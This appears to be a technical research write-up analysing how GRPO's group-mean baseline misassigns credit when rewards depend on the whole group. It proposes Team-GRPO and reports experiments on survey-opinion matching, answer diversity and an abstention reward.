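For an answer y in a group of G, let own(y) be the average reward that y earns, and let ext(y) be the average total reward of the other G − 1 answers when y is in the group. To raise the group's total reward, training should favor answers with a high own(y) + ext(y). RLOO instead subtracts the average reward of the other answers, which is ext(y)/(G − 1), so it favors answers with a high

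own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1)

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves this identity, and mean-centered GRPO moves in the same direction. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every answer and drops out. When it differs between answers, an answer gains by lowering its groupmates' rewards. The paper compares GRPO to a zero-sum tournament because one answer's gain relative to the average is another's loss.

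With two answers, a bonus for being different cancels out when the mean reward is subtracted, because both answers get it. Suppose the answers have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and each gets a bonus of 0.5 if they differ. Their rewards are 1.4 and 1.2 with the bonus, and 0.9 and 0.7 without it. The advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 in both cases.

In larger groups, part of the bonus survives. An answer that differs from its groupmates raises their bonuses by as much in total as it raises its own, so the bonus should count twice in the update. GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(G − 1) times. The fraction that remains is

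(G − 2)/(2(G − 1))

which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and never reaches one half. A trainer can compensate by tripling the bonus in groups of four, but no multiplier helps in groups of two. If the reward multiplies quality by difference, as some published methods do, a larger bonus can't fully correct the objective at any group size.

A reward that the whole group shares cancels out, whatever the group's size. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) studies the goal of getting at least one right answer in K attempts. This goal has a useful gradient, equal to the ordinary gradient times K(1 − p)^(K−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. But if the trainer gives every answer in the group a reward of 1 when any of them is right, all the rewards in the group are equal and the group contributes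 no gradient.

The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group:

advantage = group's total reward − G/(G − 1) × total reward recalculated without the answer

With ordinary rewards, this is the same as RLOO. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method estimates the second term from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch.

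### Matching the spread of human opinion

The difference matters most when a model is supposed to reproduce a range of views. Suppose a survey question has four options, chosen by 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of people. The reward for an answer is twice the share of people who chose it, minus the fraction of the other answers in its group that match it. The average reward is highest when the model gives each option as often as people chose it. The next table shows the shares that each method settles on.

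| Method | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of four | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline independent of the group | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |

In a group of two, both answers receive the same penalty for agreeing, so it cancels. Only the popularity of each option is left, so the majority answer always wins.

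The paper tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. A nine-billion-parameter model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The error is the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one. On 510 questions that were not in the training data, the error was 0.20 before training.

| Method | Two answers per question | Four | Eight |
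|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, mean-centered | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GRPO, standardized | 0.51 | 0.21 | not run |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

When trained using GRPO with two answers per question, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test items. Larger groups prevented most of this collapse, but the model ended only slightly closer to human opinion than it started. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gave an error of 0.13, so in this task the group mean worked less well than this simpler baseline.

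A developer could therefore choose a reward that favors the full range of opinion and still get a model that repeats the majority view. The reward curve might not reveal the cause, because the reward is correct and the fault lies in how the algorithm assigns credit. Even in groups of eight, the views of the smallest minorities can disappear, as the last two options do in the example. When the reward is instead agreement with the group's most common answer, as in the training runs that ended with a model answering 0 to unrelated science problems, the reward itself favors the majority, and the paper finds that GRPO's baseline changes only the step size.

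The second experiment used NoveltyBench, a test of whether a model can give several good answers to an open-ended prompt. The reward was an answer's quality multiplied by a factor that grew with the answer's distance from the other answers. The table shows averages over three runs, with ten answers to each of 400 prompts. Utility adds up the quality of the answers that are new.

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
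|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Doubling the weight on diversity from 1 to 2 made the GRPO model's answers less varied, because in a pair the diversity bonus only magnifies the difference in quality. So the finding that two rollouts are enough doesn't extend to rewards that depend on the group. GRPO would still be better for a user who wants a single answer, because its first answers scored higher.

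### A group reward for abstaining

Neither experiment tests honesty. Reproducing a population's opinions is different from reporting what is true or how certain the model is. The researchers also removed survey options such as "Don't know" and "Refused" and rescaled the remaining shares. If "Don't know" had been the option with a 10% share in the example, GRPO would have eliminated it at all three group sizes.

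The identity does apply to KARL, which gives an abstention +1 if no answer in the group is right and −1 if any is. Taken literally, this rule gives the highest possible reward to a model that never answers, because if all eight answers in a group abstain, each earns +1.

GRPO avoids this outcome because an answer benefits when the other answers' rewards fall. Suppose seven answers abstain and one is an attempt with success rate p. The attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which is less than the +1 for abstaining unless success is certain. But a right answer also lowers the rewards of the seven abstaining answers from +1 to −1, and GRPO credits the attempt with 1/7 of their combined loss. This adds 2p on average, and the total of 4p − 1 exceeds 1 when p is above 50%. Team-GRPO would count the same loss against the attempt and keep the model abstaining, even on questions it could usually answer.
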